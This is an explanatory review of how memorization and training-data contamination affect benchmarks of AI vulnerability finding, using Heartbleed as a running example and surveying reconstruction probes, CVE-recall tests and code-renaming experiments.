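# Memorization of famous CVEs and contamination in tests of AI vulnerability finding

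## What does it mean to say that a model has already seen a vulnerability?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is source code, and a good part of the rest is about source code, such as manuals, bug reports and security news. Developers and security researchers use these models to look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker can exploit. To test how well a model does this, researchers usually give it code with a known vulnerability and check whether it finds that vulnerability. But the code, the flaw and the fix have often been public for years, so the model may have been trained on all of them. A correct answer can then come from analysis, from memory, or from a mixture of the two that is hard to separate.

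A CVE is a public identifier for one specific vulnerability in one product. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, it lets several parties discuss a vulnerability and know that they mean the same one. A CWE, or weakness class, is an entry in a public catalog of kinds of software weakness, so a CVE is to a CWE roughly what one patient's case is to a disease. A patch is the code change that removes the flaw. Programmers record it as a commit, an entry in the project's public history with a short message. An advisory is a notice in which the maintainers tell users what is wrong and which version to install. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contains little or no material.

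### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, or CVE-2014-0160, is probably the best-known software bug of the 2010s. It sat in OpenSSL, an open-source library that a large share of web servers used to encrypt their connections under the TLS protocol. TLS has a "heartbeat" feature, with which one computer checks that the other is still there: it sends a few bytes of data (the payload) together with a number that gives the payload's length, and the other computer sends the same bytes back. OpenSSL took the number on trust. In simplified C, the faulty function did this:

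```c
/* msg: the bytes that arrived;  msg_len: how many arrived */
payload = read_two_bytes(msg + 1);      /* length the sender claims */
data    = msg + 3;

reply = malloc(1 + 2 + payload + 16);   /* type, length, payload, padding */
memcpy(reply + 3, data, payload);       /* copy that many bytes */
send(reply, 1 + 2 + payload + 16);
```

This code never compares `payload` with `msg_len`. Suppose an attacker sends a 24-byte message, made up of a 3-byte header, 5 bytes of data and the usual 16 bytes of padding, but claims a payload of 1,000 bytes. The server copies 1,000 bytes starting at the data. The first 21 came from the attacker, and the other 979 are whatever was next in the server's memory. The length field is two bytes wide, so a request can claim at most 65,535 bytes, which fits the "up to 64k" in the advisory that OpenSSL (2014) published on April 7, 2014. According to the US government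 alert, CISA's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, an attacker could repeat the request as often as necessary. The memory could hold passwords and the server's secret keys.

The repair is a comparison before the copy:

```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > msg_len)
    return 0;                           /* silently discard */
```

In the example, 1,019 is greater than 24, so the server drops the message. *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, by the OpenSSL developer Henson, added this test to both files that contained the faulty function. It also added a test that discards messages too short to be heartbeats.

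Sources disagree about which weakness class Heartbleed belongs to. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail* lists it under CWE-125, out-of-bounds read. MITRE's *CWE-126*, the entry for the narrower class of buffer over-reads, gives Heartbleed as an example and traces it back to CWE-130, an inconsistent length parameter. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* starts the chain of causes one step earlier, with the missing check. A benchmark that accepts only one class number will therefore mark down some answers that a security engineer would accept. It will also favor a model that remembers the database entry over one that works out the bug and picks a closely related class.

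### What a model may have seen

The code containing the Heartbleed bug has been public since March 2012, when OpenSSL released version 1.0.1, two years before the CVE. Vulnerable code is usually older than its CVE, which complicates any test that relies on training cutoffs. A model that has memorized the file could continue the function line by line, or recognize that it comes from OpenSSL. It would not learn from the file that the function is flawed, because the code carried no warning. Researchers disagree on whether such exposure counts as contamination. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) uses the term "input contamination" for cases where the training data included the test input but not the answer, and treats this as a real problem, though a lesser one than including both. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024)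 generally don't count inputs without answers as contamination, though they expect such inputs to improve scores somewhat.

Memorizing the fixing commit would help a model much more, because the commit contains both the old and new lines, and its message gives the CVE number and describes the missing check. The commit also exists in several places. BoringSSL, a related project, imported the same change and message into its own history as *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*. A model that remembers the commit could write the patch from memory, or tell which of two versions of the function is fixed by recognizing a line.

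A model's training data may also include prose about the bug. On the day of disclosure, Hoger (2014), in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, sent a public mailing list a short message with links to the advisory, the commit and a website devoted to Heartbleed. Within a day, Cryptography Engineering's *attack of the week openssl heartbleed* (2014) explained the bug in plain language. The NVD entry names the two faulty source files and has more than a hundred links to further material. A model trained on such text could explain what was wrong with the heartbeat code in `d1_both.c` without being shown any code. To use that knowledge on a test case that contains only code, the model would also have to connect the description to the function. Some pages supply that connection. Florida State University's *COP4610* course notes, for example, print the vulnerable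 function next to the explanation.

The benchmark's own label gives away the answer most directly. Benchmarks are often public files that list each function with its label, so a model that has memorized the file can return the expected answer even when that answer is wrong. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites a study of common vulnerability datasets that found between 20% and 71% of labels inaccurate. On a mislabeled case, a model that recalls the label scores higher than one that analyzes the code correctly.

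*Reveree* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents on reverse engineering, uses security exercises in which the label is a secret string, the "flag", that the solver has to extract from a program. To test for memorization, *Reveree* gave models only the written description of each exercise and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for two of the 27 exercises (7.4%) from picoCTF, a public competition for beginners. No model produced an exact flag from NYU-CTF, a harder collection. The models had no program to analyze, so the two correct flags must have come from training. This result is a lower bound on memorization, since a model may have memorized flags that it did not produce in this test.

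The test itself can also leak the label. Korda and Evron point to the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of more than 80,000 artificial test cases whose file names include the weakness class. A model can read the class from the file name without having memorized the case or analyzing the code.

Researchers have studied how much leaked answers matter, compared with leaked inputs, mainly on ordinary language tasks. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared more than 20 models on clean and contaminated parts of several benchmarks, and most models scored highest where both the question and the answer had leaked. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) planted test material in the training data of a small GPT-2-type model and found that leaked answers generally helped more than leaked inputs. One would expect the same pattern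 for vulnerabilities, but neither paper tested them.

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows which of these materials were in the training data. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and had to create a separate category, "likely present", for leakage that was plausible but impossible to prove. It used this label when a test set was online before the cutoff of a model trained on web-scale data. In most studies, the claim that a model has seen a CVE is the same kind of inference.

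### Recitation, recognition and pattern knowledge

A model that has seen Heartbleed in training may or may not make use of it, and can do so in more than one way. Recitation means reproducing a memorized text or piece of code verbatim or nearly so, as when a model is given the first lines of the heartbeat function and writes out the rest. Reconstruction probes test for recitation. Recognition means identifying code as a known vulnerable case without deriving the flaw from it. For example, a model might see the function name `dtls1_process_heartbeat` and answer "this is Heartbleed, a bounds check is missing" without ever following the variable `payload` through the code. A model could recite the function without knowing that it is dangerous, or recognize it from the name alone without being able to reproduce a single line.

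Pattern knowledge is more general. Someone who understands Heartbleed knows that a program must check any length it receives from outside against the number of bytes that actually arrived. MITRE's entry for CWE-126 shows the same mistake in a made-up program that reads messages from a network connection and copies as many characters as the message header specifies. A reader who knows the pattern will find the flaw even though the program doesn't involve TLS or use OpenSSL's code.

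Human security experts work largely from such patterns, and a test that counted them as cheating would have nothing left to measure. Palavalli and colleagues usefully define contamination as leakage that "provides a signal for the correct label" of at least one case in the test set. The general rule about lengths doesn't meet this definition, because it gives no information about any particular test case and helps just as much with a program that somebody wrote yesterday. Knowing that OpenSSL 1.0.1f lacks the check helps only with that version and its copies, so it counts as contamination if the test set includes one of them.

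The line is hard to apply, partly because a model can learn both things from the same documents. An explanation of Heartbleed gives away one test case and also teaches how buffer over-reads work. When Palavalli and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on test items from summarization and question-answering tasks, its scores often improved no more than when it was trained on other items of the same kind that were not in the test. Much of the apparent benefit of leaked answers in those experiments may therefore have come from practice on the task.

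Near-copies make it harder to say whether a model has already seen a vulnerability. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studied "semantic duplicates", training items with the same content as a test item in different form. Training on duplicates of items from MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, raised accuracy on MuSR by up to 22 percentage points but did not raise it on a comparison benchmark. Training on duplicates from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, also improved accuracy on a second programming benchmark. These results suggest that a model has learned at least some of the underlying skill if training on duplicates also raises its scores on other tests of that skill, and has learned only the test if it doesn't. For vulnerabilities, the closest duplicates are copied code. A test case from BoringSSL's heartbeat function would contain almost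 nothing new for a model trained on OpenSSL's.

### How tests count right and wrong answers

Most studies of vulnerability detection report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of a model's reports that are right, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it reported. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. Many studies also show the model patched pairs, the vulnerable and repaired versions of the same code, to test whether it can tell them apart. For Heartbleed, the two versions differ by a few lines.

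A test might contain ten such pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. If a model flags both versions in six pairs, only the vulnerable version in two, and neither version in the other two, it makes 14 reports. Eight of them are right, so its precision is 8/14, or 0.57. It reports 8 of the 10 real flaws, so its recall is 0.80. Its F1 is 0.67, but it distinguished the vulnerable version from the repaired one in only two of the ten pairs. A program that always answers "vulnerable" would have the same F1, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00.

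*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found the pattern in the example among models given extra training on vulnerability data. Those trained without written-out reasoning tended to flag repaired functions as vulnerable, since a repaired function does the same job as the vulnerable one and looks almost the same. Testing on patched pairs exposes this error, which a test set of vulnerable functions and unrelated harmless ones would hide. But a model can still answer from memory if it has memorized the fixing commit, which contains both versions and shows which one is vulnerable.

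All of these numbers measure only whether the verdict is correct. A model that calls the heartbeat function vulnerable because `memcpy` is a risky operation gets the same recall as one that sees where `payload` comes from. *Beyond True or False* (2026) therefore compares the model's stated reasons with the real cause of the flaw and records a mismatch if, for instance, the model blames the wrong variable or gives only a generic explanation. This check catches such lucky guesses, but it is less effective against recognition, because a model that remembers Heartbleed can recite the correct reason too.

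### How much exposure adds to a score

For a simple rate such as recall, the effect of exposure is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of test cases that the model has seen, s1 its success rate with exposure and s0 its success rate without. The published score S is then a mixture:

S = p × s1 + (1 − p) × s0

Had the model seen none of the cases, it would have scored s0. The difference is the inflation, the part of the score that would disappear:

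S − s0 = p × (s1 − s0)

Suppose a benchmark has 200 vulnerabilities and a model has seen 120 of them, so p is 0.6. It finds half of those (60) and 30% of the other 80 (24). Its recall is 84 out of 200, or 42%. Without exposure, its recall would have been 30%, so the inflation is 12 percentage points, more than a quarter of the published figure. If the model had instead seen 90% of the vulnerabilities, but exposure had raised its success rate only from 30% to 32%, the inflation would be under 2 points.

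Widespread exposure need not inflate a score much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates S − s0 for the benchmarks used to test Meta's Llama 3 models by comparing the score on each whole test set with the score on its clean part. It estimates that 52% of the items in Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, were contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. For two other benchmarks, PiQA and HellaSwag, both the contamination and the estimated gain were high. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, 2026) estimates the other factor, s1 − s0, which it calls the "memorization advantage". It uses altered inputs to estimate how much better eight open code models handle material they have probably seen. On CVEFixes, a widely used collection of vulnerability fixes, the advantage was unexpectedly low for every model. Djiré suggests that the models may be generalizing. The advantage would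 also be low if the models had retained little of the collection, and larger commercial models may have retained more.

The formula assumes that the seen cases would be as hard as the unseen ones if the model had not seen them. Famous bugs may well be easier, because they tend to be short and clear enough to explain in a blog post. If the model in the example would have found 40% of the 120 seen cases without exposure, against 30% of the others, the true inflation is 0.6 × (50% − 40%), or 6 points. A researcher who compares seen with unseen cases would still calculate 12 points, because the observed figures stay the same.

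F1 follows the formula only roughly, because it also depends on false alarms and is not an average over cases. If the original example also included 200 repaired functions and the model wrongly flagged 60 of them, 36 from the seen pairs and 24 from the unseen, F1 would be 0.556 on the seen part and 0.375 on the unseen part. The average of those scores, weighted 60 to 40, is 0.483, while F1 computed on the whole set is 0.488. The gap is small here, but it grows when the false alarms fall mostly on one part of the set.

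## Can models recite famous vulnerabilities or name them from their code?

The most direct way to test what a model has memorized about a vulnerability is to give it part of the material and check whether it can supply the rest. Researchers have tried this with code, commit messages and CVE numbers, and overall the models recited very little of the security material. But the tests mostly used randomly chosen vulnerabilities, and none focused on famous ones.

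### Completing a half-shown text

In a reconstruction probe, the researcher cuts a text in two, shows the model the first part and compares its continuation with the real second part. A match is evidence of memorization only if the continuation would be hard to guess. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, give an example from Defects4J, a widely used collection of ordinary (not security) bugs in Java projects. They showed codegen-multi, an older code model with 6 billion parameters, the first eleven lines of an excerpt from a repaired file. The model wrote the next twelve lines exactly as in the original, including a programmer's comment about an "upper-bound at 20% increase" that nobody would guess from the code above it.

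Researchers often accept near matches as well. One measure is the Jaccard similarity of the words in the two texts:

J = (number of different words in both texts) / (number of different words in either text)

The commit that fixed Heartbleed is titled "Add heartbeat extension bounds check". If a model wrote "Add missing bounds check to heartbeat extension", the two titles would share five of seven distinct words, so J would be 0.71. With a threshold of 75%, this answer would count as a failure even though it contains every word of the real title.

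Longer passages are even harder to reconstruct. A model that picks the right next token (a word or a piece of one) 98% of the time has about a 2% chance (0.98^200) of writing 200 tokens without a mistake. After the first mistake, it continues from its own wrong text and may drift further. A long verbatim match is therefore strong evidence of memorization, but failing to produce one is only weak evidence against it.

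### Measuring familiarity token by token

Two other probes avoid the drift by always giving the model the true text up to the point being tested. The first uses the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token. The average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text with T tokens is

NLL = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

where x_t is the token at position t, p is the model's probability for it given everything before it, and the sum runs over all T tokens. An NLL of zero would mean that the model was certain of every token. An NLL of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% per token (the geometric mean), and an NLL of 0.85 to 43%.

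The second probe, n-gram accuracy, looks at what the model writes. With n = 5, the researcher picks a number of positions in the text, and at each one the model has to produce the next five tokens:

5-gram accuracy = (positions where all five tokens match) / (positions tested)

Ramos and colleagues applied both probes to nine open models and five bug benchmarks. For comparison, they collected Java and Python code from 2024 that the models had probably not seen. Some of their results for Java were:

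| Model | NLL, Defects4J | NLL, new code | 5-gram accuracy, Defects4J | 5-gram accuracy, new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 82% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.90 | 64% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 1.08 | 44% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 1.03 | 51% | 41% |

These probes need a baseline because code is so repetitive that a model gets nearly half of the five-token sequences right in files it has probably never seen, as the last column shows. The evidence for memorization is the gap between the two sets, which is 34 percentage points for codegen-multi.

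Ramos and colleagues found only limited signs of memorization in Llama 3.1, and attribute this to its much larger training set. The 70B model's NLL is only about 1.27 times as high on GitBug-Java, a benchmark of recent bugs, as on Defects4J, but it is almost twice as high on the new Java code. The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference on the new code may arise because it is a different kind of code. The gap in 5-gram accuracy is also wider for the larger Llama model (10 points) than for the smaller one (6 points), although both had the same training data. The study therefore doesn't show that newer models memorize less, since newer models have often been larger too.

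Both probes can miss the part of a file that matters for security. Suppose a fix takes up 20 of a file's 2,000 tokens. If memorizing the fix lowers a model's NLL by 2 on each of those tokens, the average for the file falls by only 0.02. A model can also have a low NLL on a repaired file after seeing only the buggy version, because the two are nearly identical. N-gram accuracy is also sensitive to layout. Llama 3.1 70B lost a match because it put a line break before the word `self`. Outsiders generally can't compute NLL for closed commercial models.

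In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) addressed the confusion between bug and fix by checking whether each version was in the training data. They used a set of one-line Java bugs with their repairs, and models trained wholly or partly on The Stack v2, a public collection of source code. For 67% of the pairs, neither version was in the collection. When the models had to complete the code, they wrote the buggy line far more often than the repaired one, especially if the buggy version had been in the training data. Exposure to the fix helped only slightly. Yet the same models favored the repaired version when the researchers compared the lowest or the highest token probability in each line. Because the two kinds of test gave opposite results, neither is enough on its own to determine what a model has retained.

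A fourth probe alters the input. Djiré, whose low estimate for the CVEFixes collection came up earlier, made small changes to each prompt in increasing strengths and recorded the largest drop in performance from one strength to the next:

sensitivity = max over j of (m_j − m_(j+1))

Here m_j is the average performance at strength j. The assumption is that performance drops sharply after a small change if the model has memorized the answers, but declines slowly if it understands the code. By this measure Defects4J looks relatively clean, with scores of 0.2 to 0.4 against 0.5 to 0.8 for other program-repair benchmarks, whereas Ramos and colleagues found more signs of memorization in Defects4J than in the other benchmarks they tested. The two studies used different models and measured different quantities. High sensitivity can also come from a gap in the model's knowledge, as Djiré notes. Low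 sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model that gives the same verdict on every function has a sensitivity of zero regardless of what it has memorized. Performance on thoroughly memorized text might also survive small changes.

### Reciting commits and functions from PrimeVul

Evertz and colleagues ran the most direct test on real vulnerabilities, using PrimeVul, a public collection of vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects, many of them prominent. For each of 100 commits, they gave the model the project's name, the commit's identifier and the first half of its message, and asked for the full message. They then did the same with 100 functions, showing the first half of the code. They tested four commercial models or model services (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and three smaller open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B).

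None of the seven models reproduced any message or function. The count was still 0 out of 100 in every case with the match threshold lowered to a word-level Jaccard similarity of 75%.

Their training as chat assistants may have kept the models from reciting texts they had memorized. To check this, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on 1,000 complete commit messages, a method others had used to extract training data from chat models. It still reproduced none. This makes that explanation less likely for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the researchers didn't repeat the check on the other six models.

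The result is good evidence that these models could not recite typical PrimeVul entries when prompted in this way. Evertz and colleagues also searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, for addresses belonging to PrimeVul's code repositories and found none. They conclude that such data was probably not in the models' training mix and that leakage is unlikely in this case.

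That inference is weak. The search covered only the Common Crawl snapshots listed in the 2020 GPT-3 paper, and the models in the test came out years later. Developers also get code from sources other than Common Crawl. In their overview of disclosed training data, the researchers list 159 GB of code from GitHub for Codex, a 2021 OpenAI model, and note that OpenAI has not disclosed what it added to the GPT-3 data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to Djiré, one of the seven models, Qwen2.5-Coder, is a specialized code model that its developers trained on code repositories. A search of web pages can't show which repositories they used.

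Public code collections contain many well-known projects. Ramos and colleagues checked whether the repositories behind their benchmarks were in The Stack, an open collection that several developers have used for training. Depending on the version, The Stack contained 61% to 65% of the repositories behind BugsC++, their C++ benchmark, and 80% of those behind Defects4J. PrimeVul draws on the same kind of popular open-source project, so such collections probably contain a good part of its code too.

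Some of the PrimeVul texts may really have been absent from the models' training data. A collection of source files may include a project but not the version of a file from just before or just after a particular fix, which may be why Al-Kaswan and colleagues found neither version for two thirds of their pairs. Such a collection also need not contain commit messages. The experiment can't distinguish absent texts from texts that the models were trained on once and did not retain well enough to recite. This distinction matters less for inflated test scores, because a model that retained nothing gains nothing from exposure. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models retained something less than the full text, such as the fact that a certain function is vulnerable.

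### From a CVE number to its content

A CVE number is a much shorter cue than half a function. It contains only a year and a serial number, with no information about the flaw, so a model that correctly describes the vulnerability from the number alone must have memorized which vulnerability the number refers to.

Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, tested whether ChatGPT could describe CVEs from their numbers between April and June 2024. They picked 100 real CVEs at random from GitHub's advisory database, made up another 100 numbers, and asked for the title, affected product, severity, weakness class, date and description of each. For the real CVEs, 95 of the 100 descriptions were completely different from the true ones, three had some connection to them, two had a closer connection, and none was similar. Yet 96% of the answers for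 real numbers and 97% of those for made-up numbers looked credible. When the researchers asked directly whether the made-up numbers were real, ChatGPT identified none of them as fake. Only one person judged the descriptions, but with 95 completely wrong, a second judge would hardly have changed the result.

They also ran the test in reverse, from advisory to CVE number, and ChatGPT gave the right number for 94 of the 100 real advisories. ChatGPT may have copied the numbers, because the sample record printed in the paper includes the CVE number in its first line, and the paper doesn't mention removing it. The 94% should not count as evidence of memory until someone repeats the test with the numbers removed.

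Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025), in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, asked three open models how an attacker could exploit each of 500 severe CVEs, 50 from each year from 2016 to 2025. The prompt identified each vulnerability only by its CVE number. In one example, Gemma 3 27B described CVE-2024-5756, an SQL injection flaw in a WordPress plugin for email newsletters, as a buffer overflow in VMware ESXi, a system for running virtual machines. The wrong answer was detailed and coherent, and closely resembled CVE-2021-21974, a much better-known flaw in the same part of ESXi. One example can't establish a pattern, but a model that had memorized the famous flaw and used it to fill gaps would be expected to make this kind of error.

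Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that models answer such questions from general patterns rather than from memory of individual CVEs. Their main measure estimates how much an answer's wording depends on reference text supplied with the question, so it doesn't test this conclusion directly. A correct answer from memory would get no credit. The conclusion is plausible mainly because there are more than 300,000 CVEs and the models often invented details when they had no reference text.

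*Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a similar contrast between weakness classes and individual vulnerabilities. Without reference material, Llama 3 8B scored 85.4% on multiple-choice questions about weakness classes, where guessing would give 25%. On true-or-false questions about individual vulnerabilities that were probably new to it, it answered "false" every time, so its 59.2% score was just the share of questions for which "false" was correct.

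A model that fails to recall a CVE from its number may still have learned about the vulnerability under its nickname, which people tend to use when they discuss a famous bug. *HackerSignal* (2026), a test of search tools for security texts, found that some searches failed because the query used an informal name such as Log4Shell while the official database entry contained only the formal identifiers. Log4Shell is CVE-2021-44228, a flaw in a Java logging library that caused a worldwide emergency in December 2021. A model could have been trained on thousands of pages about Log4Shell and still only weakly associate the name with the number.

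For the same reason, removing CVE numbers from a test does little to stop models from answering from memory. *From Description to Score* (2025) removed them when it tested how well models rate a vulnerability's severity from its description, but acknowledges that the models may have seen some of the material anyway. If models rarely recall a CVE from its number, the description is probably the stronger cue, and the prompt still included it.

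### From the code to the name

Recognition is the form of memory that matters most for detection tests, because in those tests a model reads code and has to say what is wrong with it. The obvious way to test recognition is to show a model the vulnerable code behind Heartbleed, Log4Shell or Shellshock (CVE-2014-6271, a flaw in the Bash command shell) and ask it to name the vulnerability. A short search of the literature found no controlled experiment of this kind.

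The closest test of whether models can name a famous vulnerability from its code is an older study, *Automated Software Vulnerability Static Code Analysis Using Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Models*. Pelofske, Urias and Liebrock gave five open models 36 short vulnerable programs, with all comments and any names that gave the flaw away removed, and asked for the weakness class and the vulnerable line. Two of the programs correspond to real CVEs. The models never gave the right class or the right line for the code behind CVE-2009-3549 in 5,000 attempts, about 1,700 of which produced an answer in a usable format. They almost never did for the other program, an example of CVE-2002-1869. Neither CVE is famous, the models are weak by current standards, and the researchers did not ask for the name of the vulnerability. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a strong model would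 recognize Heartbleed.

Anecdotes are weak evidence without a control. Abdullah and colleagues mention a Reddit discussion about ChatGPT supposedly leaking details of reserved CVEs, which are numbers that an organization has set aside but not yet described in public. In their test, ChatGPT wrote credible advisories for almost all of the CVE numbers they had made up. So a detailed answer about a reserved CVE is not evidence of a leak unless the details later turn out to be right.

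A screenshot of a model naming Heartbleed from its code would have a similar weakness. The model could have recognized the code, but it could also have guessed from the function's name, `dtls1_process_heartbeat`, or from the type of flaw. A controlled test would need at least two comparisons. The first is the repaired version of the same function. A model that still answers "Heartbleed" has recognized the file and overlooked the fix. The second is newly written code with the same mistake, which would show how often the model attaches a famous name to any missing length check.

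It is also unclear whether models detect widely discussed CVEs more often. The same search found no study that compares detection with popularity for individual vulnerabilities, though such a study could use the popularity score based on GitHub activity that *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) proposes. The closest evidence is earlier work, cited in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025), which suggests that models are less likely to identify vulnerabilities from less common weakness classes. Even a clear link for individual CVEs would be hard to attribute to memorization, since famous bugs may be easier to find anyway.

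### Why random commits say little about famous bugs

Seven models failed to recite random PrimeVul entries, but this is very weak evidence that models haven't memorized famous bugs.

Part of the reason is sampling. PrimeVul contains 6,004 functions labeled as vulnerable. If ten of them were famous and the researchers had drawn their 100 functions from this group, the chance of including even one famous function would have been about 15%. A result of 0 recited functions out of 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%. In this group, that would be about 180 functions that a model could recite.

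Famous bugs also appear more often in training data than random ones. An ordinary fix may appear in one repository and a few copies, while the Heartbleed code and explanations of it appear in far more places. Ramos and colleagues expect a model's NLL to be especially low on material repeated many times in its training data, and Defects4J, the most widely used of their benchmarks, showed the strongest signs of memorization. A sample of mostly obscure commits tests the material a model is least likely to have retained.

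Recognizing a function requires much less than reciting it, because the function's name may be enough to recognize it, while reciting it means getting hundreds of tokens right in order. In Evertz and colleagues' experiment with deliberately leaked test cases, for example, the leaked cases raised the score of a small model that only had to label functions, not write out any code.

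## What happens to detection when the code is renamed or obfuscated?

To test whether a model recognizes a vulnerability or works it out, researchers can change how the code looks without changing what it does. A model that analyzes the code should still find the flaw, but one that relied on familiar names should miss it more often. The renaming loss is the score on the original code minus the score on the renamed code. Researchers have often found such losses, but their cause is hard to establish because good names also help a model that has never seen the code.

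### Ways to change code without changing its behavior

Renaming is the mildest form of obfuscation. These lines come from the repaired heartbeat function, in the same simplified form as before:

```c
payload = read_two_bytes(msg + 1);
data    = msg + 3;
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > msg_len)
    return 0;
```

After renaming, they might look like this:

```c
v1 = f1(v2 + 1);
v3 = v2 + 3;
if (1 + 2 + v1 + 16 > v4)
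    return 0;
```

Both versions do the same thing, but the names in the second no longer show that `v1` is a length claimed by the sender, or that `v4` is the number of bytes that arrived. A careful reader could work this out from the rest of the program. Some traces of the original survive, such as the sum 1 + 2 + 16 and the call to the standard function `memcpy` elsewhere in the function. A model might recognize Heartbleed from these, so a small drop in detection after renaming doesn't rule out memorization.

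Renaming has to give a variable the same new name everywhere it appears. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a study of code recovered from compiled programs, distinguishes this from scrambling, which picks a new random name at every occurrence. Under scrambling, `payload` might become `v1` in one line and `v4` in the next. The reader can then no longer trace a value through the program, so even a model that analyzes code properly would fail.

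In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) sort 19 techniques into three classes:

- Layout changes affect names, comments, spacing and the choice between equivalent constructs, such as two kinds of loop. This class also includes rewriting part of a program in another language.
- Data-flow changes affect how a program stores values. The constant 16 might become a calculation, or several variables might move into one array.
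- Control-flow changes affect how the program arranges its steps. Flattening puts the steps into one large loop, in which a variable determines what runs next. Virtualization turns the program into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter that executes them.

Stronger obfuscation techniques, such as virtualization, remove more of what a model could recognize, but they also make the code harder to analyze. A large drop in detection after virtualization is therefore weaker evidence of memorization than the same drop after renaming.

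### Old answers to changed tasks

The clearest evidence that names can trigger memorized answers comes from general programming tasks rather than security. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the output of Python programs. They used 37 complex examples from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, and 96 solutions to programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They then changed only the names, replacing them with neutral placeholders such as `var1`, strings of look-alike characters, words from unrelated fields, or misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

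To check for memorization, the researchers also had GPT-4o write new inputs for which the correct output differed from the one in the public benchmark, and removed tasks with only a few possible outputs, where a match could be chance. A model that still gives the old output has probably memorized it. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, but on ClassEval it did so twice with the original names and never after renaming.

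These are small counts, but they are much better evidence than an ordinary drop in accuracy, because the wrong answer itself points to its source. Le and colleagues also interpret the drop in accuracy after renaming as a sign of memorization. Their figures for LiveCodeBench don't fit that explanation well:

| Model and names | Accuracy, original inputs | Old outputs, new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original | 82.9% | 13 |
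| GPT-4o, look-alike | 68.7% | 5 |
| GPT-4o, misleading | 82.3% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, original | 80.2% | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, look-alike | 56.4% | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, misleading | 75.5% | 3 |

Misleading names suppressed the old outputs most, but they reduced accuracy less than look-alike names did, and they hardly changed GPT-4o's accuracy. If accuracy fell because the models lost access to memorized answers, misleading names should have reduced it the most. Look-alike names probably reduced accuracy so much because it is hard to keep track of several variables with nearly identical names. Some memorized answers evidently contributed to the original scores, but the size of the drop doesn't show how many.

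A similar test could work for vulnerabilities. If a model wrongly reported that the repaired heartbeat function still lacked the check, but did so less often after renaming, the original names probably helped trigger the report.

### Renaming in vulnerability tests

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the earlier renaming tests on vulnerable code. Its framework, SecLLMHolmes, has 228 test scenarios from eight weakness classes: 48 hand-written programs, 150 altered versions of those programs, and 30 scenarios made from the vulnerable and repaired versions of 15 real CVEs. The eight models tested date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones.

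The paper's summary reports that changed names or added library functions led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2, a Google model, and 17% for GPT-4. These figures don't isolate renaming. The detailed results do, for five models with three prompts each. For every combination of model and prompt, the researchers counted how many of 12 answers changed from right to wrong:

| Change to the code | Total over 15 sets of 12 answers | Most in any one set |
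|---|---|---|
| Random parameter names | 7 | 2 |
| Random function name | 8 | 3 |
| Extra spaces | 9 | 2 |

Random renaming did about as much damage as adding spaces, which removes no information. Some of the changes in the answers may be noise, because two of the five models didn't always give the same answer to the same question, even with the randomness setting at zero. The counts also leave out answers that changed from wrong to right.

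Misleading names caused many more errors. When Ullah and colleagues named unsafe functions `non_vulnerable`, up to 8 or 9 of 12 answers changed from right to wrong for the two PaLM 2 models and Code Llama 34B, compared with at most 3 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some models clearly relied on a name more than on the code. But this isn't evidence that they had memorized CVEs, because the researchers wrote these programs themselves and did not test the renaming on real CVEs.

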